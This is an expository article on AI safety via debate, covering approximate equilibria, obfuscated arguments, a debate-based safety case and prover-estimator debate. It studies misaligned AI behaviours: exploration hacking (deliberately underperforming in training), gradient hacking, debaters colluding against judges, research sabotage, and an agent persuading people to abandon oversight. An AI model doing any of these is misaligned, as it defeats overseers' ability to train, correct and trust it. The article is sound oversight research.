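# Approximate equilibria and imperfect play in AI safety via debate

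## The debate game, and what it means to play it imperfectly

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. It is one response to the problem of scalable oversight. Human feedback is a good training signal only while the human can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, and that gets harder as systems produce research and software that no reviewer has time to go through. If a second system earns its reward by exposing the first one's mistakes, the judge only has to follow their argument, which may narrow to one small point.

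The theorems about debate show that players who play the game perfectly, or nearly perfectly, give honest answers. Trained systems do not play perfectly, so how much of this guarantee holds for them depends on what "nearly" means. Defining it takes a little game theory.

### The rules and the training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is deliberately zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. A bonus for both debaters when both seem honest would invite them to collude on consistent but false statements. In many later versions, one player, Alice, gives and defends an answer, and the other, Bob, challenges it.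 A debate protocol consists of the rules of the debate and the way the verdict is converted into a payoff for each side.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob, reviewing it, claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob picks out the step that calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can then look up the version and settle the matter without understanding the program. The full case for the code is a huge tree of claims and counterclaims, and the debate has followed a single path down it. That path is good evidence about the tree only if both players chose their moves well, just as an amateur can learn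 from one game of Go which professional is stronger only if both were trying.

Training works by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. One network can play both sides of a debate, with the verdict as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to favor whatever won. As the network gets better at defending answers, it also becomes a harder opponent for itself. Human judges are slow, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, users need only the opening answer and can skip the debate.

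"AI safety via debate" rests its scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, debaters who lie will be refuted and lose, so self-play will push both sides toward honesty. The paper treats the claim as empirical but supports it mostly with a theorem, along with a small test on images of handwritten digits.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The theorem replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the problems in the class P. A judge who checks a proof from a single agent reaches the larger class NP. An opponent enlarges the class again: Alice wins a two-move debate on a question q if she has a move x₀ such that H accepts whatever Bob replies. With n moves the condition for her to win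 is

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1,

which reads "there is a first move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a further move for Alice", and so on. Let n grow polynomially with the length of the question, and formulas of this shape capture exactly the class PSPACE: all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Perfect play in turn-limited Go is in this class, and so is simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

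Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with a debate over how many primes there are below x, a number n bits long. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge does only some arithmetic, whereas counting the primes directly would take about 2^(n/2) steps by the best method the paper cites.

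In every round, though, Bob must say which half-count is false, so he needs to know the true counts. The theorem assumes he can compute them, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and call the complexity results analogies. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain that finding the flawed sub-problem may be far harder than writing the sub-problems down, which is a serious obstacle for debaters who can't solve every problem in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) changes the definition of debate to require that the honest debater finish in polynomial time, where the original set no bound.

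### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

We can define the terms with a toy version of the game that uses invented numbers. Each entry is Alice's average payoff per question, and Bob's payoff is its negative.

| | Bob accepts every answer | Bob checks superficially | Bob checks thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest on every question** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice lies on 5% of questions** | +0.03 | +0.035 | −0.05 |
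| **Alice lies on every question** | +0.6 | +0.7 | −1 |

The middle row is 5% of the bottom row. Bob does worse with superficial checking than with none, assuming that a weak challenge fails and makes the lie look more convincing.

A *best reply* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Bob's best reply to a liar is to check thoroughly, and Alice's best reply to a Bob who accepts everything is to lie on every question. The *minimax value* is the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Honesty guarantees Alice at least 0, and thorough checking stops her from getting more, so the value is 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can do better by changing alone. The only one here is the top right cell, where Alice is honest and Bob checks thoroughly.

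Now allow some slack. In an *α-approximate equilibrium* neither player can gain more than α by any change of strategy, however large. Write u(A, B) for Alice's payoff when she plays A and Bob plays B. The conditions are

u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B) + α for every alternative A′, and
u(A, B′) ≥ u(A, B) − α for every alternative B′.

The smallest α that satisfies both conditions is the pair's strategic slack, which is zero at an exact equilibrium. In the middle cell of the right-hand column, Alice lies on 5% of questions, Bob catches every lie, and she loses 0.05 on average. She would gain 0.05 by being honest, and Bob has nothing to gain by changing his strategy. The pair is therefore a 0.05-approximate equilibrium, even though Alice sometimes lies.

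*Exploitability* is a property of one strategy rather than a pair. It is how much more than the game's value an opponent can win by playing the best reply to that strategy. Lying on 5% of questions is exploitable by 0.05, lying on all of them by 1, and accepting everything by 0.6. For any pair of strategies, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone equals the sum of the two exploitabilities, so at an α-approximate equilibrium neither strategy is exploitable by more than 2α.

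Some debate theorems instead use a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the order of play matters. One player (the leader) commits to a strategy, the other sees it and gives a best reply, and the leader's commitment is the one that gives her the highest payoff given that reply. If Alice leads, her three rows give her payoffs of 0, −0.05 and −1, so she picks honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an approximate version, in which Bob's reply to every possible Alice strategy is within α of the best reply, and Alice's commitment is within α of the best she could make given how Bob replies. Such a guarantee means that for each dishonest Alice strategy there is a Bob strategy that beats it, though different Alice strategies may require different Bob strategies.

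A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the opponent does. Thorough checking is dominant for Bob, since no other column gives him a higher payoff in any row. Alice has no dominant strategy in this table, because she does better by lying when Bob is credulous. Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable when honest play is dominant for both sides than when it is only a Stackelberg equilibrium. This makes sense because a player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to adjust to what the other is currently doing.

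The last term is *local equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by a small change, though a large one might help a lot. Suppose each player can move only one row or one column at a time, and they start in the bottom left cell, where Alice lies about everything and Bob accepts everything. If Alice lies less, her payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.03. If Bob starts checking superficially, he loses an extra 0.1. So neither moves, although Bob would gain 1.6 by switching straight to thorough checking. This cell is a local equilibrium only because the players are limited to single steps. If Bob could check thoroughly on one question in a hundred and leave the rest of his play unchanged, he would gain immediately. But training changes a network's weights a little at a time, and a small change is not guaranteed to produce such a mixture.

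### A strategy covers every question

In these definitions, a strategy is a complete rule for what a debater would do on every question and at every turn the argument could take, rather than a way of arguing one particular debate. For a trained system, the rule is in the network's weights. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) draft the argument that a developer might one day give for the safety of a debate-trained system. They explain in a footnote that their equilibrium holds between policies that determine the play in all debates, and that a debater has reached it when no other policy would raise its expected payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the same idea into their formal game, which draws each question at random from a distribution.

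So "approximately optimal" describes average play. Buhl and colleagues describe it as optimal play "most of the time". In the table, a slack of 0.05 came from an Alice who is perfectly honest on 95% of questions and loses outright on the rest. The same slack could come from an Alice who makes a minor misstatement on every question and loses 0.05 points each time. We can't tell from the slack alone which Alice we have, or which questions the first one lies on.

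The same goes for branches of the argument. Suppose Bob can't handle a certain line of attack, but his current opponent never tries it. The weakness doesn't affect his average payoff against that opponent. It does count under the definition of approximate equilibrium, which covers every strategy Alice could switch to, including one that uses that attack. A debater can therefore have an excellent win rate against his current opponent and still be highly exploitable.

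Irving and colleagues recognised this gap in the theory from the start. In section 5.5 of their paper, on the neighbourhood around the equilibrium, they concede that no practical system can reach optimal play and that "what matters is approximately optimal play". They hope that near the optimum both debaters still try to be honest and convincing, sometimes missing an argument but not setting out to mislead, though they call this "far from a solid argument". They expect that adding randomness to the complexity-theoretic model could give a proper definition of near-optimal play. They separate the question of whether such play is honest from whether an optimisation algorithm can find it. They also warn that behaviour near equilibrium depends heavily on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much credit the judge gives for a better argument compared with exposing a flaw in the other side's.

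The same paper gives a reason to doubt this hope. When only winning or losing counts, a debater who is behind has an incentive to gamble, and misleading the judge may be one way to do it. The gamble gains nothing against a perfect opponent but can succeed against one who sometimes misses things, so Alice has less reason to be honest the more Bob misses. Irving and colleagues suggest that replacing the win or loss with graded scores might penalise such gambles, though this would demand more of the judge.

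### When neither debater can find the flaw

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over physics puzzles that a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. One puzzle asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with ten minutes to read and decide. The early debates went badly because dishonest debaters dodged questions, took over the framing, and changed the meaning of their words when a claim came under attack. The team rewrote the rules to deal with these tricks, for instance by letting a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. The remaining problem was arguments too big for either debater to understand.

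In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and reported that they had no fix for it. An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly say where. It has many steps and only a few bad ones, so checking steps at random will almost surely miss the bad ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debater can have a best reply but be unable to compute it. Suppose N is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can tell she is wrong by running the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N is composite but doesn't produce a factor. Alice supports her claim by dividing the range from 1 to N into intervals and asserting that each contains no factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but to identify it he would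 need to know roughly where a factor lies. If he could do that reliably in every round, he could factor N. For a 2,048-bit number, choosing the correct half of the remaining range about 2,048 times would be enough. No known method factors such numbers in polynomial time (the RSA encryption system relies on this), so Bob guesses. He almost certainly picks an interval that contains no factor, and the judge finds that Alice was right about it.

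Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would make debate unworkable. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof of the primality test is much easier to check than a factorisation is to find, so the absence of any known error is evidence for the proof but little evidence about the intervals. They were more worried about the physics questions, because for every one they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that they could not tell apart from an honest one. Honest arguments also grew large. Two of their examples had already reached around thirty claims with less than half of the tree written out, and at the ends of the branches the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win. A dishonest Bob can also complain that "there is a flaw in there somewhere" when the argument is sound.

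Their recipe for building such arguments is nearly mechanical. Alice supports her answer with a sub-claim that is true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats the step. In formal logic, she defends a claim C by picking a proposition P whose truth neither debater can determine and asserting (1) "if P, then C" and (2) "if statement 1 is true, then C". When C is true, both statements are true. When C is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on P. If she defends each statement in the same way with fresh propositions, after d rounds she has made 2^d claims, of which exactly one is false when C is false. After ten rounds, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it if he can only guess.

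So the PSPACE result does not carry over to debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater runs in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the much more modest class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full for a judge who can use randomness to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* traces the loss to the recursion. The debaters avoid expanding the whole tree only if Bob can choose the branch containing the error at each level, and a Bob who doesn't know where the error is has to check every step.

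### Where imperfect play comes from

If Bob lacks the computing power to check thoroughly, the right-hand column of the table is no longer available to him. In the game that remains, the bottom left cell is an exact Nash equilibrium. Alice lies on every question, Bob accepts every answer, and neither can do better by switching, so strategic slack is zero. Training could converge fully and pass every test of convergence, because the fault lies in the set of strategies available to the players. More training cannot fix that, but a new protocol might, if it gives Bob a good reply that he can compute. Prover-estimator debate attempts this by having Bob put probabilities on Alice's sub-claims instead of searching for the false one.

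When training is incomplete, the column is still in the table, but Bob isn't playing it. He may have stopped training too early or be stuck in a local equilibrium. He may also have reached the column and drifted away. Irving and colleagues describe this danger in a case where both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Bob can drift because, as the top row of the table shows, all three of his strategies earn the same reward against an honest Alice, so his reward gives him no reason to stay thorough. Suppose he checks fewer and fewer answers. His reward doesn't fall until he is checking fewer than three in eight, when Alice starts to gain by lying on every question. At exactly three in eight, her expected gain from the lies he misses (0.6 × 5/8 = 3/8) equals her expected loss from the lies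 he catches. Better training methods can in principle deal with all of these problems, for example by keeping old opponents in the pool so that Bob still meets liars, although Irving and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed to work.

A debater may also hold back on purpose. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. A Bob of this kind could check thoroughly but never does so when the training algorithm could reward it. His reward levels off just as it would if he were stuck or had reached the limit of his computing power, and giving him more of the same training or a bigger computer does not raise it.

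## The view that near-optimal play is good enough

Training will always leave debaters some distance from equilibrium. The optimistic view is that this is acceptable, because players who are close to equilibrium in payoff give few wrong answers, and some jobs can be done safely despite a few errors. Buhl and colleagues develop this view into a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It is a sketch because many details depend on future research, and writing it out shows which parts of the argument are missing.

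They imagine an AI company whose system is slightly better than people at AI research. One copy of it, the agent, works in an offline datacentre. Developers send in a question, such as how a program that lets a model operate a computer should cache its context. The agent runs for perhaps twelve hours, does work that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. (Another copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and it needs a separate argument.) The danger is sabotage, since an agent could fake its data or plant a false result. The developer has trained the agent by debate and has to defend four claims:

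1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers on at most a small share of questions.
3. The error rate stays below a known limit during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

The two claims about deployment depend on how the developer runs the system. Debates over the agent's answers and actions continue during deployment, and the developer keeps retraining the agent on the results, which works against a rising error rate as the original training did. For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires and show that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the next reset. A checker model also debates the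 finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The worry that errors might cluster on the most important questions applies mainly to the two deployment claims. In comments on a forum version that UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) published, one co-author calls the last claim the weakest part of the sketch, partly because an agent might persuade people to abandon the set-up or tamper with the retraining.

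*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presents this kind of plan as a middle way between testing and formal proof. Testing alone covers only the cases that testers think of. A formal proof that a model meets its specification on every input would be ideal, but "seems hard". The plan is instead to prove that the equilibria of the game are honest, then gather evidence that training has reached one. The developer only has to check whether the model could have earned more reward, without defining scheming or looking for it inside the model. Training already records the reward that the model receives.

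### Evidence that training has converged

Buhl and colleagues split the convergence claim into parts. A pair of debaters at an approximate global equilibrium must exist within realistic limits on computing power, training must have reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must also be approximately global.

They want a mathematical proof of existence. In prover-estimator debate, it would show that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. To show that training has settled, they would point to diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. The step from local to global is much harder to support. Their evidence, which they call weak, is that algorithms can solve tabular Stackelberg games in polynomial time. A tabular game is small enough to write out as a table of strategies, and debate between language models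 is far larger. Pfau adds that proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point. Training a modern network is usually not a convex problem.

Safety cases also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. One is that the argument trees might be enormous. A model may know something through rules of thumb it absorbed from many examples, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument could take far more steps than training can explore. Another is that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, might get stuck in a local minimum, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against this. A model might also engage in gradient hacking, using its knowledge of the training process to steer how its own weights change. Buhl and colleagues set this aside by assuming that the system is not extremely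 superhuman. They worry most about exploration hacking, though they admit that this ranking is "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence for it blank in their diagram.

To rule out exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues need what they call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that neither debater is forgoing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Nobody yet knows how to get these. Pfau would like to find training algorithms that come with evidence that no policy near equilibrium is exploration hacking, but he says "we're pretty far from such results". Buhl and colleagues suggest, for instance, training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would add. They also suggest sampling many arguments from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate what a debater should be able to find. The proposal closest to the game theory is to freeze Alice and keep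 training Bob. If her payoff hardly falls, that is evidence she was not exploration hacking. In effect, this test gives a lower bound on Alice's exploitability. A large fall proves that she had a weakness, but a small one could also mean that Bob failed to find one, or chose not to.

One commenter on the forum version objects that getting exploration guarantees is most of the difficulty of the whole problem. A model might know something, such as an arbitrary password, that trial and error would almost never discover. Guaranteeing exploration in such cases would amount to getting an AI to reveal any knowledge that people can verify, and the commenter doubts that this is much easier than alignment in general. The commenter also expects debaters to keep getting stronger with more training, so developers would never see a plateau that indicated when to stop. An author replies to a related worry,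 that the debaters might collude against the judge. A debater who deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could get a higher reward by mentioning it, so evidence that no such gains remain would also be evidence against collusion. The author concedes that all of the proposed methods may fail, and the paper concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The commenter's point about plateaus raises a question that theory can answer, which is how close to equilibrium the debaters need to be.

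### From slack to error rate

A safety case has to establish that the equilibrium answer is correct. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the two closest earlier models of learning in debate assume this, and treat debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff table.

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, that would take far too much computing power to run. M writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every branch. The developer would prove that debaters near equilibrium give the same answers as a slightly perturbed M, and then argue that those answers are mostly true. M could still be wrong. For example, a debater might use one word in two senses in different sub-claims, and judges who see only the ends of branches might not notice. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over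 training, but shared biases would not.

The link between slack and errors can be written as a general inequality, which extends the last step of a proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for prover-estimator debate. It needs two facts about the protocol:

- Alice has an honest strategy A* that earns her at least v − c on average, whatever Bob does.
- Against any Alice who answers a share γ of questions wrongly, Bob has a reply B′ that holds her average payoff to at most v − γΔ + η.

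Here v is the payoff that honesty would earn if nothing went wrong. Δ is the payoff gap, the expected payoff Alice loses by giving a wrong answer when Bob replies well. c is the payoff honesty loses even when Alice plays it well, for instance because she can't convince the judge of some true answers. η is Bob's shortfall, the part of the penalty for wrong answers that even his best available reply fails to impose. He can often reduce it by using more computation. A biased judge increases c, because honest Alice loses questions she should win, and η, because Bob can't get some of her lies punished.

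Now take any α-approximate equilibrium (A, B) in which Alice's error rate is γ. She can gain at most α by switching to A*, which would earn her at least v − c, so

u(A, B) ≥ v − c − α.

Bob can gain at most α by switching to B′, so

u(A, B) ≤ v − γΔ + η + α.

Her payoff has to lie between these limits, so v − c − α ≤ v − γΔ + η + α. The v cancels, and rearranging gives

γ ≤ (2α + η + c) / Δ.

The slack counts twice because each player may fall short by α. In the toy game of the previous section, v, c and η are all zero and Δ is 1, so a slack of 0.05 allows an error rate of up to 10%. Play reaches this limit if Alice lies on 10% of questions and Bob checks 11 answers in 16 thoroughly and accepts the rest. Alice then loses 0.05 on average. Each player could improve their payoff by 0.05, Alice by always being honest and Bob by checking every answer thoroughly.

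The optimistic view is appealing largely because this derivation assumes so little. It holds whether Alice errs through ignorance or malice, and it covers lies that no tester has thought of. It also uses only two of the many strategy changes covered by the definition of equilibrium, Alice's switch to A* and Bob's switch to B′. A developer who could show that neither switch would gain a debater much would not need to rule out the others. But both strategies may be far from the debaters' current weights, which is why a local equilibrium is not enough. The bound is also on an average. Li and colleagues confirm that a protocol that works only on average over questions is enough for an equilibrium with honest answers on all but a small fraction of them, though they prefer a guarantee for each question.

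### The same slack with two payoff gaps

Suppose that c and η are zero and that training has reached a slack of α = 0.01, which looks close to perfect play because payoffs run from −1 to 1. If Δ = 1, the error rate is at most 2 × 0.01 / 1, or 2%. If Δ = 0.001, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 20, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A gap of 0.001 can easily arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a simple recursive debate in which Bob picks a sub-claim at random at each level. With ten sub-claims per level and three levels, he finds the single flaw in one debate out of 1,000, so the gap is 1/1,000 and honesty is rewarded only slightly more than lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a positive gap is not enough for efficient training, because the debaters in this example would have to play about 1,000 debates to see one in which Bob catches the flaw.

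A better proof would not remove this failure, because it occurs in a version of the toy game where lying lowers Alice's payoff by 0.001 instead of 1 when Bob checks thoroughly. If Alice lies on every question and Bob checks every answer thoroughly, she could gain only 0.001 by becoming honest, and Bob could gain nothing by changing his strategy. That gain is a tenth of the permitted slack, so their play counts as near-optimal even though every answer is wrong.

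Training would have to reduce the slack to 0.00001 to bring the limit back down to 2%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 would not help, because it would multiply both the slack and the gap by 1,000, and only the ratio between them matters.

The ratio also determines how strong a flat training curve is as evidence. If Alice receives +1 or −1 in each debate about equally often, her average over n debates has a sampling error of roughly 1/√n. With a gap of 0.001, it takes about a million debates to reduce that error to the size of the gap, which is the whole difference in average payoff between an Alice who is always honest and one who never is. Measuring a slack of 0.00001 this way would take about ten billion debates. With a gap of 1, the developer could learn a good deal from a few thousand. The convergence claim and the claim about error rates are therefore linked, because a larger payoff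 gap both makes the debaters' progress easier to measure and leaves more room for slack. In prover-estimator debate, the proven gap depends on the stability and depth of the argument.

### Errors under optimal play

Even if training removed all the slack and Bob had no shortfall, the inequality would still allow an error rate of c/Δ. Kovařík and Carey (2019) show in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that c can be large. They define debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and study how large it can be when both debaters play optimally.

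They work mostly with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole list. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing N features each. They can't lie about a feature, since the judge could check it and punish the lie, but they can choose which ones to show. The judge starts from the correct probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, without accounting for how the debaters chose the evidence. A debater's score is the distance between the judge's final belief and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that belief and the debater's own answer.

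If the true answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, and optimal debate has no error. With N + 1 features, this can fail. Suppose that the features are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Odd and even remain equally likely until the judge has seen every flip. An honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent can fill the remaining turns with irrelevant features. The judge's belief therefore stays at ½, and the only optimal answer for either debater is ½, which is always wrong by ½. A debater who gives the true answer against an opponent who says ½ scores −½. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and the honest debater falls short of that value by c = ½.

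The error can be even larger in a single world. For example, suppose each feature is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the question is whether N + 1 of them are all exactly 1. In a world where they are, the honest debater reveals N of them, but the judge still assigns probability 0 to the last one being exactly 1. Optimal debaters therefore both answer no, and the error is 1, the largest possible. Such worlds have probability 0, so they add nothing to the average error, whereas debate fails on the coin-flip question in every world.

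Kovařík and Carey built these questions to make debate fail. Their effect on the average depends on how often real questions resemble them. If honesty lost half a point on 2% of questions, c would be 0.01. With Δ = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit on the error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, which is still compatible with the optimistic view. But some real debates look similar. Kovařík and Carey describe a debater who raises an alarming but misleading point that the other side needs several turns to explain away, and so stalls until the judge runs out of patience.

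They also find conditions under which optimal debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything. In one version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the features steadily shrink in importance, so that the i-th can shift the true answer by at most L/2ⁱ. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This bound is L/32 after 25 rounds and L/1,024 after 100.

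A developer without an answer key would want a way to tell which kind of question is being debated. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, when optimal debaters give different answers, the one who argues second gains the difference between the answers, so if swapping changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a small change does not show that the debate is close to tracking it. In the coin-flip debate, both players answer ½ and the order does not affect their payoffs, yet the answer is always wrong.

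## How much slack the prover-estimator theorem allows

The limit on the error rate, γ ≤ (2α + η + c)/Δ, is useful in practice only once someone has proved values of η, c and Δ for an actual protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have done this for prover-estimator debate, which they designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Their 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem, which they corrected in a version dated 23 July 2026. That version added Chen, Li and Xun as authors and changed the definition of a stable argument. Accounts of the protocol from 2025 use the old definition.

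### The protocol, round by round

Bob only assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, so Alice is the one who has to find a mistake. If neither player can locate the flaw in her argument, Bob wins.

Alice opens with an answer to a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice collects a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

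1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule, such as a majority vote, for deciding a claim from its sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the 2^q ways in which the sub-claims could be true or false.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations and applies the rule, which gives 1 (true) or 0 (false). Alice wins or loses the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "about right", she gets nothing either way.
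5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over.

After d rounds, Alice says one last time whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high, and the judge rules on the claim directly. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The first d rounds check only whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gave a claim a probability of 0.2 and his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 0.9, one of the two must be wrong, and Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of the mismatch. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening answer, 1/16 and 1/4 for the rounds, and 1 for the judge's ruling. In general, the stake for the opening answer is 1/ρ^(d+1).

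### Stable arguments

The number ρ also limits how fragile an honest argument may be. Suppose that, under Bob's distribution, each individual sub-claim has the wrong truth value with probability at most x. A split is *ρ-stable* if, for every x and every such distribution, the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρx.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to reverse one sixth of all the studies. He keeps the error per study smallest by picking that sixth at random from the two thirds in favour. Each favourable study is then reversed with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and the majority fails every time. An error of 1/4 per study produces an error of 1 in the claim, so ρ = 4.

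The definition has to allow for coordinated errors like these. Suppose four of six studies are in favour and a tie does not count as a majority. If each of the four were wrong independently with probability 1/4, the majority would fail 68% of the time. A Bob who always makes exactly one of the four wrong gives each the same probability of being wrong, but destroys the majority every time. Alice can pursue only one sub-claim, so it matters to her how wrong Bob's probability for a single sub-claim has to be. The corrected definition uses the probabilities of individual sub-claims, called marginal probabilities.

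Closer votes are less stable. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and reversing any one of those 50 overturns it, so ρ = 50. A large unanimous vote has a ρ of about 2. If a claim needs all of its q sub-claims to hold, as a proof needs all its steps, then ρ = q.

### Why a lie costs Bob more than it saves

Suppose a true claim is debated for two rounds with ρ = 4, and Bob gives it a probability of only 0.2. This cuts Alice's expected opening reward from 1/64 to 0.2/64, which saves Bob 0.0125. Alice says his estimate is too low and splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob can stay consistent by choosing probabilities for the sub-claims that again imply 0.2, but because the split is stable, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.8/4 = 0.2. Alice knows the true answers and picks the sub-claim where he is furthest off. If he stays consistent in the second round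 too, at least one probability must be wrong by 0.05. The judge rules on that claim at a stake of 1, and Alice wins 0.05, four times what Bob saved.

Giving the true probabilities in the first round would not have helped him. They would have implied a value of 1, against his earlier 0.2, and Alice would have won 0.8 × 1/16, which is also 0.05. His best policy is to be honest from the start, in which case Alice earns exactly 1/64.

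The first half of the main theorem, called completeness, generalises this example. If Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim that could come up, and every split is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.

### When Alice lies

The second half, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For every Alice strategy A there is a Bob strategy, computable by a circuit that can consult A at each step, that holds her average payoff to at most

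P[A answers correctly]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The proof allows η to be as small as we like, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. The proof does not require Alice's argument to be stable.

The composite number N from the primality example shows how Bob can do this without finding her mistake. Alice says that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to √N into ten intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. The example uses three rounds, but a real cryptographic number would need far more. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "N is prime" a probability of 0, so Alice's opening reward is 0. He then gives a distribution in which exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, with each equally likely. This agrees with his earlier answer that N is composite, so Alice wins nothing in the round. Each interval has a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. Alice splits one of them into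 ten, and after the third split Bob gives the remaining interval a 0.999 probability of containing no factor. If Alice says that this is too low, she wins 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero.

If N is prime and Bob plays the same way, all of Alice's claims are true, but she wins only 0.001 each time. A stable argument would have earned her at least 1/256, or about 0.004. Bob profits from lying because her argument needs all ten intervals to be free of factors, so its ρ is 10, not 4. Without stability, Alice still gains nothing by lying, but she may earn almost nothing for being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that they need stability for usefulness but not for safety.

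### Building Bob from Alice's own tests

Most obfuscated arguments lack the symmetry of the intervals, so the proof uses a general procedure to construct Bob's probabilities. The procedure starts by giving all 2^q combinations the same probability, then checks whether any test can distinguish Bob's answers from the truth. A test is a small program that can consult Alice's strategy. It takes a question and a set of answers, drawn either from Bob's distribution or from the truth, and returns a number between −1 and 1. It succeeds if its average output differs between the two cases by at least δ. Every way for Alice to exploit Bob's mistakes amounts to such a test. If a test succeeds, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities slightly to narrow the difference, then checks for another.

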